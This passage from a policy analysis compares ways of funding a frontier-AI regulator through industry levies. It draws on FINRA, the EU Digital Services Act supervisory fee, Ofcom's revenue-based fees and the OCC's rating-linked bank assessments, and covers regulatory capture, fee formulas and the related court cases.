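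Providers might not be able to pass on the full amount. If competition forced them to absorb a third of it, they would bear $100 million and their customers $200 million. Brokers offer a precedent, since many of them pass the Trading Activity Fee on to investors. In the SEC notice, FINRA estimated the effect of its increases by assuming in one case that investors bore 65% of that fee and in another that they bore all of it.

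One weakness of the scheme is that much of the regulator's income could pass through a single cloud company. If one company supplied half of the computing, it would collect $150 million and pass it to the regulator, which is half of the regulator's income. Some of the largest cloud companies, including Google, also develop frontier models. Such a company would bear only a modest part of the cost itself, but a legal challenge or late payment by it would hurt the regulator far more than losing developer A.

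A related problem, which Thomas does not address, is that a charge on sales of computing would miss developers that own their data centres, because they buy no computing from a provider. If the law counted their own use as well, they would have to put a price on it, and a developer that valued $40 billion of computing at $20 billion would save $20 million a year at the 0.1% rate. When the provider and customer are separate companies, a false figure would show up as a mismatch between their accounts, but a developer that supplies itself has only one set of accounts to check.

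Most of the money would come from customers who do not build frontier models. A hospital that spent $10 million on computing would contribute $10,000 towards supervising frontier developers. Thomas sees this breadth as an advantage, because companies that run foreign or freely downloadable models on American computers would also contribute. But it stretches the principle that payers should have a reasonable connection with the agency they fund. The charge also does not vary with risk. A developer that used an extra $1 billion of computing would pay $1 million more whether it ran safety tests or made its model better at hacking.

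### Would companies be funding their own examiners?

The main objection to all these plans is that examiners may go easy on the companies that pay them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) draws its closest comparison with the credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers paid to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

Critics can point to FINRA's own record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", a kind of public risk rating, but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting,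 which advises firms involved in securities litigation, identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

This evidence is limited but consistent with the theory that FINRA is lenient with its members. One year is a short time to judge a new power, and SLCG applied its own criteria to public records. The evidence also doesn't show that industry funding is the cause, since a publicly funded agency can also be timid or slow. The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect too, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous rating agency, whereas a broker cannot choose a rival to FINRA. Under a compulsory levy, firms can influence their regulator only collectively, through its board, its budget and the government.

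Thomas's main safeguard is the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and all would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove a governor, so the president could not dismiss governors at will, as he now can the heads of independent agencies. Member developers would elect the industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

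Because candidates for independent governor need the industry governors' support, companies have a good deal of power over who counts as independent. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, five industry votes could block a candidate. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. The rule would probably produce them, but it would also tend to screen out anyone with a reputation for being hard on AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar worry about FINRA, which they call "composition drift": the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

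The government would also have to approve the budget, which is a stricter check than the SEC's power over FINRA's fees. This would stop industry governors from quietly underfunding the examiners, but only if the supervising agency wanted strong examiners. Thomas would build that agency inside the Commerce Department, which he admits leans towards industry. The lower limit on the charge may therefore protect the body's independence more than budget approval does, because it would hold even if both the board and the agency wanted a weak regulator.

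Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the make-up of a board can solve the problem, and propose dividing funding by function. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the standards that define a "safe" or "tested" model. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tied together their funding and access to their models, including models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

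Separating the standards would be fairly cheap. Twenty specialists on Thomas's $1 million salaries would cost $20 million a year, a fifteenth of the budget in the example above, and a government grant or a few foundations could cover that. The paper leaves the funding source open. It is least specific about evaluation, the function that prompts the objection, and does not settle who would pay the evaluators. Whoever builds the testing tools also has some influence over the standards, because a standard is hard to enforce if no available tool can check it. If companies funded good tools for detecting hacking skills and poor ones for detecting deception, the standards would probably end up stricter on hacking. The science of measuring AI risk is weak enough that outsiders might not notice the imbalance.

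*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government examine developers at first. Private verifiers could take part once officials had certified that enough competent ones existed. Developers would pay for the examinations through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. ARI wants the cap to reflect the size of the market, because it could not be very tight in such a small market. If a verifier worked only for five developers, for example, at least one of them would have to supply 20% or more of its income.

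### From a regulator to a voluntary accord

A national regulator looked likely for a few weeks in the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear how the body would be funded. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised Hassabis's version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency with the power to block model releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

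The administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally. By late August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Instead, on 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. The signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards. On legislation, the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

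The accord sets up no common fund, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. This is closer to the old credit-rating model than any of the plans for a regulator were. A compulsory levy would at least have prevented a company from dropping an examiner who asked awkward questions. Under the accord, the main protection is the committee of the company's own directors.

The idea of a self-regulatory organisation survived in a weaker form. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up such an organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Thomas thinks the president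 could sponsor a voluntary organisation under existing law, but that compulsory membership and binding rules would need an act of Congress.

Meanwhile, the administration is putting the accord into practice. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December and agreed dates with them, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January. If they keep to those dates, the auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. There will be no federal levy when New York's starts.

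## The European Union's supervisory fee for large online platforms

The European Union has charged large internet companies for their own supervision since 2023, while American plans for a national levy stalled. The charge falls under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. The law's strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates as "very large". A service meets the threshold if 10% of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, use it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission supervises these services itself, and the fee pays for that work. There were 28 of them at the end of August 2026, according to Dayanc (2026) in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*.

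New York's legislature left "pro rata shares" undefined, but the EU's lawmakers specified that the fee depends on each service's average monthly users in the EU. They also capped each company's fee according to its profit, and both choices have been challenged in court.

### How the Commission calculates the fee

The method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides that total among the services by their number of users. It then limits what any one company pays to 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. Before the cap, service i owes

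C × (U_i × T_i) / Σ(U × T)

where C is the estimated cost, U_i stands for the service's monthly users and T_i is the fraction of the year for which its designation was in effect. A designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company, when the stricter duties begin. A company with several very large services, such as Google, adds up the amounts for all of them.

A very profitable company with few users pays far less than the cap of 0.05% of profit. The Commission can charge a company €10 million only if the company made at least €20 billion in profit. If a company belongs to a group, the Commission uses the whole group's profit.

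Companies must send their accounts by 31 August. If a company doesn't, the Commission presumes it has not reached its cap, according to the version of the rules the Commission sent to national governments, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023). A company therefore cannot lower its fee by withholding its accounts. The Commission sends provisional bills by 30 September, gives companies two weeks to respond, and makes its final decisions by 30 November. Payment is due by the end of the year, so the Commission has the money before it starts spending it.

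### What the fee has raised

The European Commission charged €58.2 million in supervisory fees in 2024 (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2025) and €54.8 million in 2025 (report of the same title, 2026).

| Year of charge | Year it pays for | Estimated cost to recover | Actual spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2m | €45.8m | −€0.5m |
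| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2m | €42.6m | +€15.7m |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8m | not yet reported | not yet reported |

The fee regulation requires the Commission to report the amount charged to each provider, but it has published only the totals. This makes the fee harder to check, because the total is fixed and each company's bill therefore depends on the other companies' figures. Since no company pays more than 0.05% of its profit from the previous year, the companies that shared the €58.2 million must have made at least €116 billion in combined profit that year.

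The large surplus for 2025 arose partly because the Commission hired more slowly than planned. It recruited 80 people that year, but many started late, and it spent €8.1 million less on staff than estimated. Other spending was €7.6 million below the estimate. The Commission will deduct the surplus from its estimate for 2027, so the companies will get the money back through lower fees two years after they paid it.

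A levy can evidently raise money faster than a regulator can hire people. Even with the levy, the Commission still pays public-sector salaries. Its supervision work in 2025 took the equivalent of 138 full-time staff. Contract staff did two-thirds of that work, at an average cost of €126,839 each, including overheads. By contrast, Thomas assumed $1 million for each engineer in a plan for an American AI regulator.

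In addition to the companies' fees, taxpayers paid €3.6 million in 2025 for the Commission's work under the Act, covering tasks such as general policy guidance and support for enforcement against smaller services.

### How the cap moves the bill

Suppose the Commission needs to raise €45 million from four companies, each with one platform that was designated all year. Platforms P and L have 100 million users each, but P belongs to a highly profitable group and L makes a loss.

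| Platform | Users | Group profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100m | €40bn | €10.00m | €20.00m | €14.67m |
| L | 100m | loss | €10.00m | €0 | €0 |
| Q | 200m | €60bn | €20.00m | €30.00m | €29.33m |
| R | 50m | €2bn | €5.00m | €1.00m | €1.00m |
| Total | 450m | | €45.00m | €51.00m | €45.00m |

L pays nothing and R pays €1 million of its €5 million share, which leaves €14 million to collect. The Commission charges this to P and Q in proportion to their users, so P pays €3.33 million of L's €10 million share and Q pays €6.67 million. If Q had earned only €50 billion, its fee would have been capped at €25 million, and P would have paid €19 million. The Commission repeats the process until it has allocated the full amount.

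The fees are the same as if L and R had first paid their caps and P and Q had then split the rest in proportion to their user counts. L could therefore report half or twice as many users without changing any of the four fees. A company far above its cap has no financial reason to dispute its user count, but P and Q do.

The fees can also fall short if the payers' profits are too low. If P's profit halved, the four caps would add up to €41 million, and the Commission could not charge anyone for the remaining €4 million. The fee regulation has no rule for that case. None has been needed so far, because the payers include some of the most profitable companies in the world.

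An AI regulator could not rely on this. If New York adopted the same cap, an office that cost $10 million a year would need payers with combined profits of at least $20 billion, and Thomas's $300 million regulator would need payers with $600 billion. If some developers made losses and others belonged to profitable conglomerates, the conglomerates would pay nearly all the fees, up to their caps. A developer could also lower its cap by spending more on training. An extra €1 billion training run, if the developer expensed it that year, would cut its maximum fee by €500,000, even though the run might well give supervisors more to do.

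The European Commission defends the profit test as a measure of a company's economic capacity. It argued in the memorandum attached to the fee regulation that the fee should not threaten a provider's viability, and that a loss-making provider should therefore pay nothing, even if its losses come from an unrelated business. The cap also suits not-for-profit services. But profit is a poor measure of whether a fast-growing company can afford a fee. A developer with €20 billion of investors' money in the bank could lose €5 billion in a year and still easily pay €10 million.

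The companies that pay the difference objected before the scheme began. In its response to the draft rules, the technology trade association CCIA (2023) argued that no service should have to pay the amounts that exceed another's cap. The Commission replied that the Act required it both to recover its full costs and to respect the cap. The other companies or the taxpayer must therefore make up the shortfall, and the Act does not provide for the taxpayer to do so.

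### Whose count of users?

The Act bases the fee on the number of users, but users are hard to count. If someone watches videos on a phone and a laptop, with or without an account, a company can count one user or two. The Act requires platforms to report their own average monthly users, and these reports can lead to designation.

For the 2023 fees, the Commission used estimates of how many people use apps and websites from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of the companies' own numbers. It applied one method to every service. In the General Court case *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the Commission said that the companies had used different methods and data sources, that some had claimed confidentiality, and that it had too little time before its deadlines to make the numbers comparable.

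TikTok (case T-58/24) and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (case T-55/24), both sued. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that providers reported and, if it doubted them, demanded more information. It also argued that the common method discriminated between platforms and produced a different number from the one used for designation. According to *Meta and TikTok Challenge EU Supervisory Fee Under Digital Services Act*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, TikTok complained that the method counted people twice if they used more than one device, and Meta objected to a cap based on its parent company's figures instead of its subsidiary's. The Commission replied that if the cap were not based on group profit, a company could reduce its fee by rearranging its subsidiaries.

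As the General Court noted, the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, so double counting matters only when it inflates some services' figures more than others'. In the example above, suppose the outside data count a quarter of P's users twice but count Q's correctly. P then appears to have 125 million users, and its fee rises from €14.67 million to €16.92 million. Q pays €2.26 million less, so it has no reason to point out the mistake.

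A platform knows more about its users than any outsider, but it can count them using whichever definition gives the lowest number. SensorTower and Similarweb have no stake in the fee, but they can only estimate user numbers from outside. Applying the same standard to every platform is probably worth some loss of accuracy when the purpose is to divide the cost of supervision among them. But designation depends on whether the absolute number reaches a threshold, so an outside estimate that is 10% too high could put a service under supervision by mistake.

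### The judgments of 10 September 2025

The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to the Commission's decisions, annulled the 2023 fee decisions against both companies because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal instrument. The Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for the fee in a "delegated act", a regulation that it makes after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block. The fee regulation is a delegated act, but it only lists three possible sources for the number of users: the provider's reports, information requested from the provider, and "any other information available". The Commission had put the counting method in an annex to the individual decisions sent to each company, which bypassed those checks.

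The Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would need updating almost every year as measurement techniques changed. The judges rejected this argument, noting that the Act anticipated such changes and gave the Commission the power to make delegated acts to address them. The Commission also claimed that it needed to protect confidential data, but the annex contained none of those data.

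Much of the scheme survived. The court accepted that the Commission may use a single method for all platforms and need not prefer the platforms' own figures to other sources. It found no fault with the obligation to pay. Because the question of the legal instrument was enough to decide the case, the judges did not rule on TikTok's other complaints, including those about the group-profit cap and the rule that passes one company's unpaid share to the others. Those parts of the scheme remain in force.

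The court also temporarily kept the annulled decisions in effect, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission must replace them within a reasonable period of at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It could do so by amending the existing fee regulation or adopting a new one (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*).

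The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*) and also appealed in TikTok's (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026). The 12 months do not start while the appeals are pending, so the Commission did not have to act by September 2026. It has apparently not issued replacement rules. In August 2026, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that there was still no clear counting method and that the court challenges continued.

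The number of lawsuits had grown to eleven by the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission: three each from Meta and TikTok, two from Google, and one each from Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. All the companies have nevertheless paid. Only Meta paid late for 2024, eight days after the deadline and with interest.

If the Commission loses its appeals, it will have to recalculate Meta's and TikTok's fees for 2023 under a new method. If either bill falls, other companies should in principle have paid more, but it is unclear whether the Commission could reopen bills that they paid years ago. It might have to absorb the loss. A fixed total protects a regulator's income from errors in the charging base only while the regulator can still correct every company's bill.

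### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Older search engines have been paying the fee for years, and Google Search is one of the services in Google's lawsuits.

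OpenAI has not yet owed a full year's fee for ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives ChatGPT until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, while Dayanc puts the deadline at the end of December. If the designation takes effect on 31 December, T for 2026 is 1/365, and OpenAI owes one day's share of a year's fee. If it takes effect in January, the fee for 2026 is zero. Either way, OpenAI should receive its first substantial bill in November 2027, with a cap based on its worldwide profit in 2026.

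If OpenAI reports a loss for that year, it will pay nothing, and the companies below their caps will cover the cost of supervising ChatGPT. Some of them may be its competitors in AI, such as Google and Meta. Even with a profit of €2 billion, OpenAI would pay at most €1 million.

If OpenAI becomes profitable enough for its user count to matter, the parties will have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's figure is for ChatGPT search, but many people use ChatGPT to write or program without searching the web. An outside firm that measures website visits or app use may be unable to tell which users searched. Brandstätter expects the lack of a clear method to cause particular trouble for such hybrid services.

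The Commission already supervises some AI through its oversight of ordinary platforms. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against X over risks, including manipulated sexual images, from Grok, a chatbot built into the platform. The investigation does not raise X's fee. Like the American schemes, the EU fee takes no account of how dangerous a service is or how well its owner manages the risks. The Commission punishes misconduct with fines. In July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, about ten times the total fees it charged all companies in 2025.

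The number of users is a reasonable guide to some of the harms the Act covers, since illegal content or a harmful recommendation system can do more damage when it reaches more people. It is a much weaker guide to the risks that concern supervisors of frontier AI. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack counts the same as someone who asks it for a recipe, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no public users.

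### Britain charges by revenue

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, bases its fees on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, companies pay if their worldwide revenue from the services Ofcom regulates is at least £250 million, unless their UK revenue from those services is below £10 million. The fee does not depend on profit, so a large company that makes a loss still has to pay.

If P, L, Q and R split the same €45 million bill in proportion to revenue, and L had €20 billion of their combined €280 billion, L would pay €3.2 million. Under the EU's method, it pays nothing. This would be the main difference between the two systems for AI developers that have billions in revenue but spend even more.

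If fees are based on revenue, the regulator also does not have to decide whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. But only revenue from regulated services counts, so companies with other businesses have to divide up their income. Conglomerates would have to do the same if New York charged by AI revenue alone. Dividing up revenue would be awkward even for a company that makes only AI if it sells a single subscription covering web search, writing and programming.

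## US bank supervisors paid by the banks they rate

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the federal agency that supervises national banks and federal savings associations, and fees from those institutions fund it. Unlike New York and the European Union, the OCC charges a firm more if it rates the firm badly, adding a surcharge of 50% or 100% to most banks' fees. But banks can choose their supervisor by choosing their charter, the licence under which they operate, and a bank that switches from a national charter to a state one stops paying the OCC. The agency can therefore gain or lose money by rating a bank harshly, depending on whether the bank stays.

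### How the OCC calculates a bill

Banks pay on 31 March and 30 September, and the charging base is the total assets on their balance sheets, which they report to their supervisors every quarter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) gives the formula for each half-yearly payment:

C + (A − E) × D

Here A is the bank's assets, E is the size at which its band begins, C is the payment due at that size, and D is the rate for the band. The charge has bands, like FINRA's fee on brokers' revenue, but its rates fall steadily as the bank gets bigger. Under the 2026 schedule in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), each extra million dollars of assets adds $82 to the half-yearly bill of a very small bank and $27 to that of a bank with more than $250 billion.

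A bank with $100 billion of assets is in the OCC fee band that starts at $40 billion. In each half of 2026 it owed $2,872,493, made up of $1,208,933 for the first $40 billion and $1,663,560 for the other $60 billion. The OCC is cutting its rates by 25% for 2027, which reduces each half-yearly payment to about $2.15 million, or about $4.31 million for the year.

The surcharge comes next. Under the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, a bank with a composite CAMELS rating of 3 pays an extra 50%, and one with a 4 or 5 pays an extra 100%. The percentages apply only to the fee on the first $250 billion of assets. With the 25% cut applied to the 2026 schedule, the annual bills are:

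| Assets | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $13,269 | $19,904 | $26,538 |
| $1 billion | $69,030 | $103,545 | $138,060 |
| $100 billion | $4.31m | $6.46m | $8.62m |
| $1 trillion | $41.42m | $46.70m | $51.97m |

Because of the $250 billion limit, a rating of 3 raises the trillion-dollar bank's bill by only 13%. The limit was $40 billion until the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2024) raised it for 2025. At 2027 rates, the surcharge for a rating of 3 would be at most about $907,000 a year under the old limit, compared with $5.27 million under the current one.

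The OCC bases the surcharge in each payment on the bank's rating on the last day of the preceding December or June. A bank that it downgrades in early January pays nothing extra until September, and one that it upgrades in January still pays the surcharge in March.

The OCC justifies the surcharge by pointing to the cost of supervising weak banks, the first reason for risk-based charges discussed earlier. That cost could plausibly explain the amounts. The agency will charge $131 an hour for special examinations in 2027. At that rate, the $34,515 surcharge on a $1 billion bank with a rating of 3 would buy 263 hours, or six to seven weeks of one examiner's time. For a $100 billion bank, it would buy about 16,400 hours. But the surcharge depends only on size and rating, so a bank with one easily understood problem pays as much as a bank of the same size and rating with a dozen obscure ones.

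The surcharge is a weak deterrent. If the $100 billion bank earned 1% on its assets, a rating of 3 would add fees equal to 0.2% of its $1 billion profit. Other consequences of a poor rating matter far more. The bank may face limits on expansion, and it pays a higher deposit insurance premium. The regulators also cite research that found banks lent substantially less after a downgrade.

The OCC's fees have fallen quickly. In September 2025 the OCC cut its rates by 30% on assets below $40 billion and by 22% on assets above that. With the further cut for 2027, the $100 billion bank will pay 44% less than it would have at the rates of early 2025, and any surcharge will fall by the same proportion. The agency says it has become more efficient and that its surplus had grown larger than it needed. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026), it also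 wants to encourage new entrants to the federal banking system. The OCC has a reason to attract banks because it competes with other regulators for the fees they pay.

### How examiners reach a rating

Examiners grade each bank from 1 to 5 in six areas. Capital adequacy is whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses, and asset quality is mostly about whether borrowers are likely to repay. The other areas are management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank could find enough cash if depositors wanted their money back) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners base the grades on the bank's financial reports, its loan files and what they learn from its managers.

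Examiners then choose a composite rating on the same scale. No formula determines it from the six grades. It is normally close to them, but the rules in force since 1996 tell examiners to give "special consideration" to Management. If a bank got a 3 for Management and a 2 for everything else, the average would be 2.17, yet an examiner could reasonably choose a composite of 3 rather than 2, and that judgement alone would raise the bank's levy by half.

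The Management rating often decides a bank's composite rating. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together the federal and state bank regulators and maintains the CAMELS system, proposed revising the system in May (Federal Register, 2026). The regulators' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 for the proposal suggested that Management influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Management also depends most on opinion. An examiner can calculate a bank's capital ratio, but must judge whether its directors ask hard enough questions.

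Still, the ratings contain information about risk. The FFIEC's notice cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025), who found that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone, so examiners evidently learn something from working inside the banks. Researchers could establish this only because thousands of banks have been rated over several decades and many of them have failed.

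### Confidential grades and rare appeals

US regulators give highly confidential CAMELS ratings to more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). A bank's directors and senior managers learn its rating, but its depositors and competitors do not. The usual justification is that news of a poor rating, such as a 4, could start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to be frank with examiners, since what they admit will not become public.

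Keeping ratings secret also has drawbacks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that a bank generally cannot challenge its rating in public. Outsiders also cannot see when a regulator has been too lenient with a large fee payer. The OCC has to keep secret which banks pay surcharges, because that would reveal their ratings. An AI regulator funded by five developers would struggle to keep a surcharge confidential if it published its budget or if developers had to disclose what they paid.

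A bank that disagrees with its rating has 60 days to appeal in writing within the OCC, either to the deputy comptroller in charge of the division that issued the rating or to the agency's ombudsman, who reports directly to the Comptroller. The bank's board must approve the appeal, and a decision normally follows within 45 days. The rating usually stands during the appeal. The ombudsman contacts the bank 60 days after the decision, and again 60 days after the bank's next examination, to check for retaliation.

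Banks rarely use the appeals procedure. In 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions and received 11 appeals. The ombudsman sided with the supervisors in ten and reached a split decision in the other, according to the OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026). Informal talks may have resolved most disputes before banks appealed. But the agency worries that banks expect an unfair hearing or fear that an appeal would damage their relationship with their examiners.

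In February 2026 the OCC proposed having a three-member board decide appeals instead of the ombudsman. The OCC's chief national bank examiner would sit with two people from outside the agency, each serving a single one-year term, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Overhaul Of Appeals Process*. The board would review each case afresh, without deferring to the examiners. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Rule To Restructure Supervisory Appeals Process* reports that the OCC expects more appeals and a substantially higher rate of reversal. By mid-November the OCC's list of bulletins included no final rule. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, opened its own appeals office in August, with a panel of three officials who have supervisory and banking experience, according to Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*.

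Easier appeals would correct some unfairly harsh ratings, but banks won't appeal ratings that are too favourable. If reviewers overturn only harsh ratings, the average rating will become more favourable even if examiners had erred equally often in both directions. To correct this bias, someone would have to review a random sample of favourable ratings, but the depositors and taxpayers who would benefit don't know what the ratings are.

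### The revision of 2026

The FFIEC's proposal was the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. It would keep the six components and the five-point scale but stop giving the Management component special consideration. Examiners could generally rate a bank's Management 3 or worse for poor risk management only if that poor management had created "material financial risk". Exceptions would cover unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of the law. A composite rating of 4 or worse would require observable financial deterioration or material financial risk.

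The proposal would also remove several factors that examiners now consider under Management, including whether the bank has capable successors for its leaders and how well it responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Examiners can now consider other relevant factors as well. Under the proposal, they could do so only if exceptional circumstances or changes in business practice justified it, and they would have to explain their reasons in writing.

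For a bank whose only faults are in its paperwork, this could mean a rating of 2 instead of 3. If the bank had $100 billion of assets, its annual levy would fall from $6.46 million to $4.31 million. But the regulators mainly argue that examiners have spent too much time on documents and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. They also hope that fewer downgrades over minor procedural faults will lead to more lending.

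Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future trouble. The regulators concede that ratings might become less informative, though they consider this unlikely, and that banks might neglect controls that no longer affect their ratings. The new threshold is also unclear. In August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors had all objected that "material financial risk" had no clear legal meaning.

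Silicon Valley Bank's ratings complicate both sides' arguments. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, its examiners lowered the bank's Management rating to 3 in 2022 but still rated its liquidity and sensitivity to market risk satisfactory. The bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The examiners had missed both weaknesses when they graded the bank's financial condition, although their Management rating did give a warning. Under the proposed standard, they would have had to show that bad management had created material financial risk at a bank whose financial risks they had just rated satisfactory.

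On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the final CAMELS revisions, which keep the focus on material risks, and recommended that its members adopt them. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts the revisions through its own procedures. The ratings that determine the first surcharges of 2027 will therefore still give the Management component special consideration.

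### Would another examiner give the same grade?

If what a firm pays depends on its rating, two competent examiners should rate the same firm alike. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tests this by comparing the CAMELS ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks. State supervisors and a federal agency (the FDIC or the Federal Reserve) take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually at intervals of 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines whose turn it is, a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient supervisor.

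Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The states then offset part of this difference by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse assets, lower profits and higher capital ratios. This suggests that the federal teams made banks admit to bad loans and hold more capital against them. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the financial crisis.

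The OCC's own banks are not part of this rotation, but its surcharge shows what such disagreements could cost. If a $1 billion bank stayed the same but got a 2 from one team, a 3 from the next and a 2 from the first team again, its annual bill at the OCC's prices would rise from $69,030 to $103,545 and then fall back to $69,030.

Funding might explain part of the gap. State banking departments depend largely on fees from the banks they charter, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not charge these banks for routine examinations. State supervisors were more lenient, as this explanation would predict, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. The researchers found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, perhaps because a harsh rating can reduce lending in their own state, and that differences in resources also contributed. They found no support for the idea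 that state examiners were lenient in the hope of working for the banks later.

Ratings can depend as much on the individual examiner as on the agency. In *Noisy Experts?* (2024), Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue compared examiners' ratings with benchmarks calculated from the banks' own data. The ratings differed substantially from the benchmarks, and knowing who the examiner was helped predict a bank's rating even when banks had the same fundamentals. These differences between examiners had lasting effects on banks' capital and lending. Examiners gave about 50% weight to their subjective view of management, and they disagreed about how much weight to give more objective matters, such as capital.

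A simple algorithm that the researchers tried predicted banks' health less well than the examiners did. Moderate limits on the examiners' discretion worked better, making the ratings both less noisy and more informative. This gives some support to the FFIEC's decision to reduce the weight on Management, but it will not be clear whether its limits are moderate or excessive until some banks have failed under the new system.

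If examiners differ at random, some firms overpay and others underpay, but the regulator's total income stays roughly right, and averaging two independent ratings reduces the error. Averaging helps less when an agency is lenient towards its largest payers, because a second rating from the same agency is likely to repeat the mistake.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had the worst record of any fee-funded US bank supervisor. Congress created it in 1989 to supervise thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in mortgages, after hundreds of them had failed. Like the OCC, it funded itself through assessments, and it also charged thrifts more if it rated them poorly.

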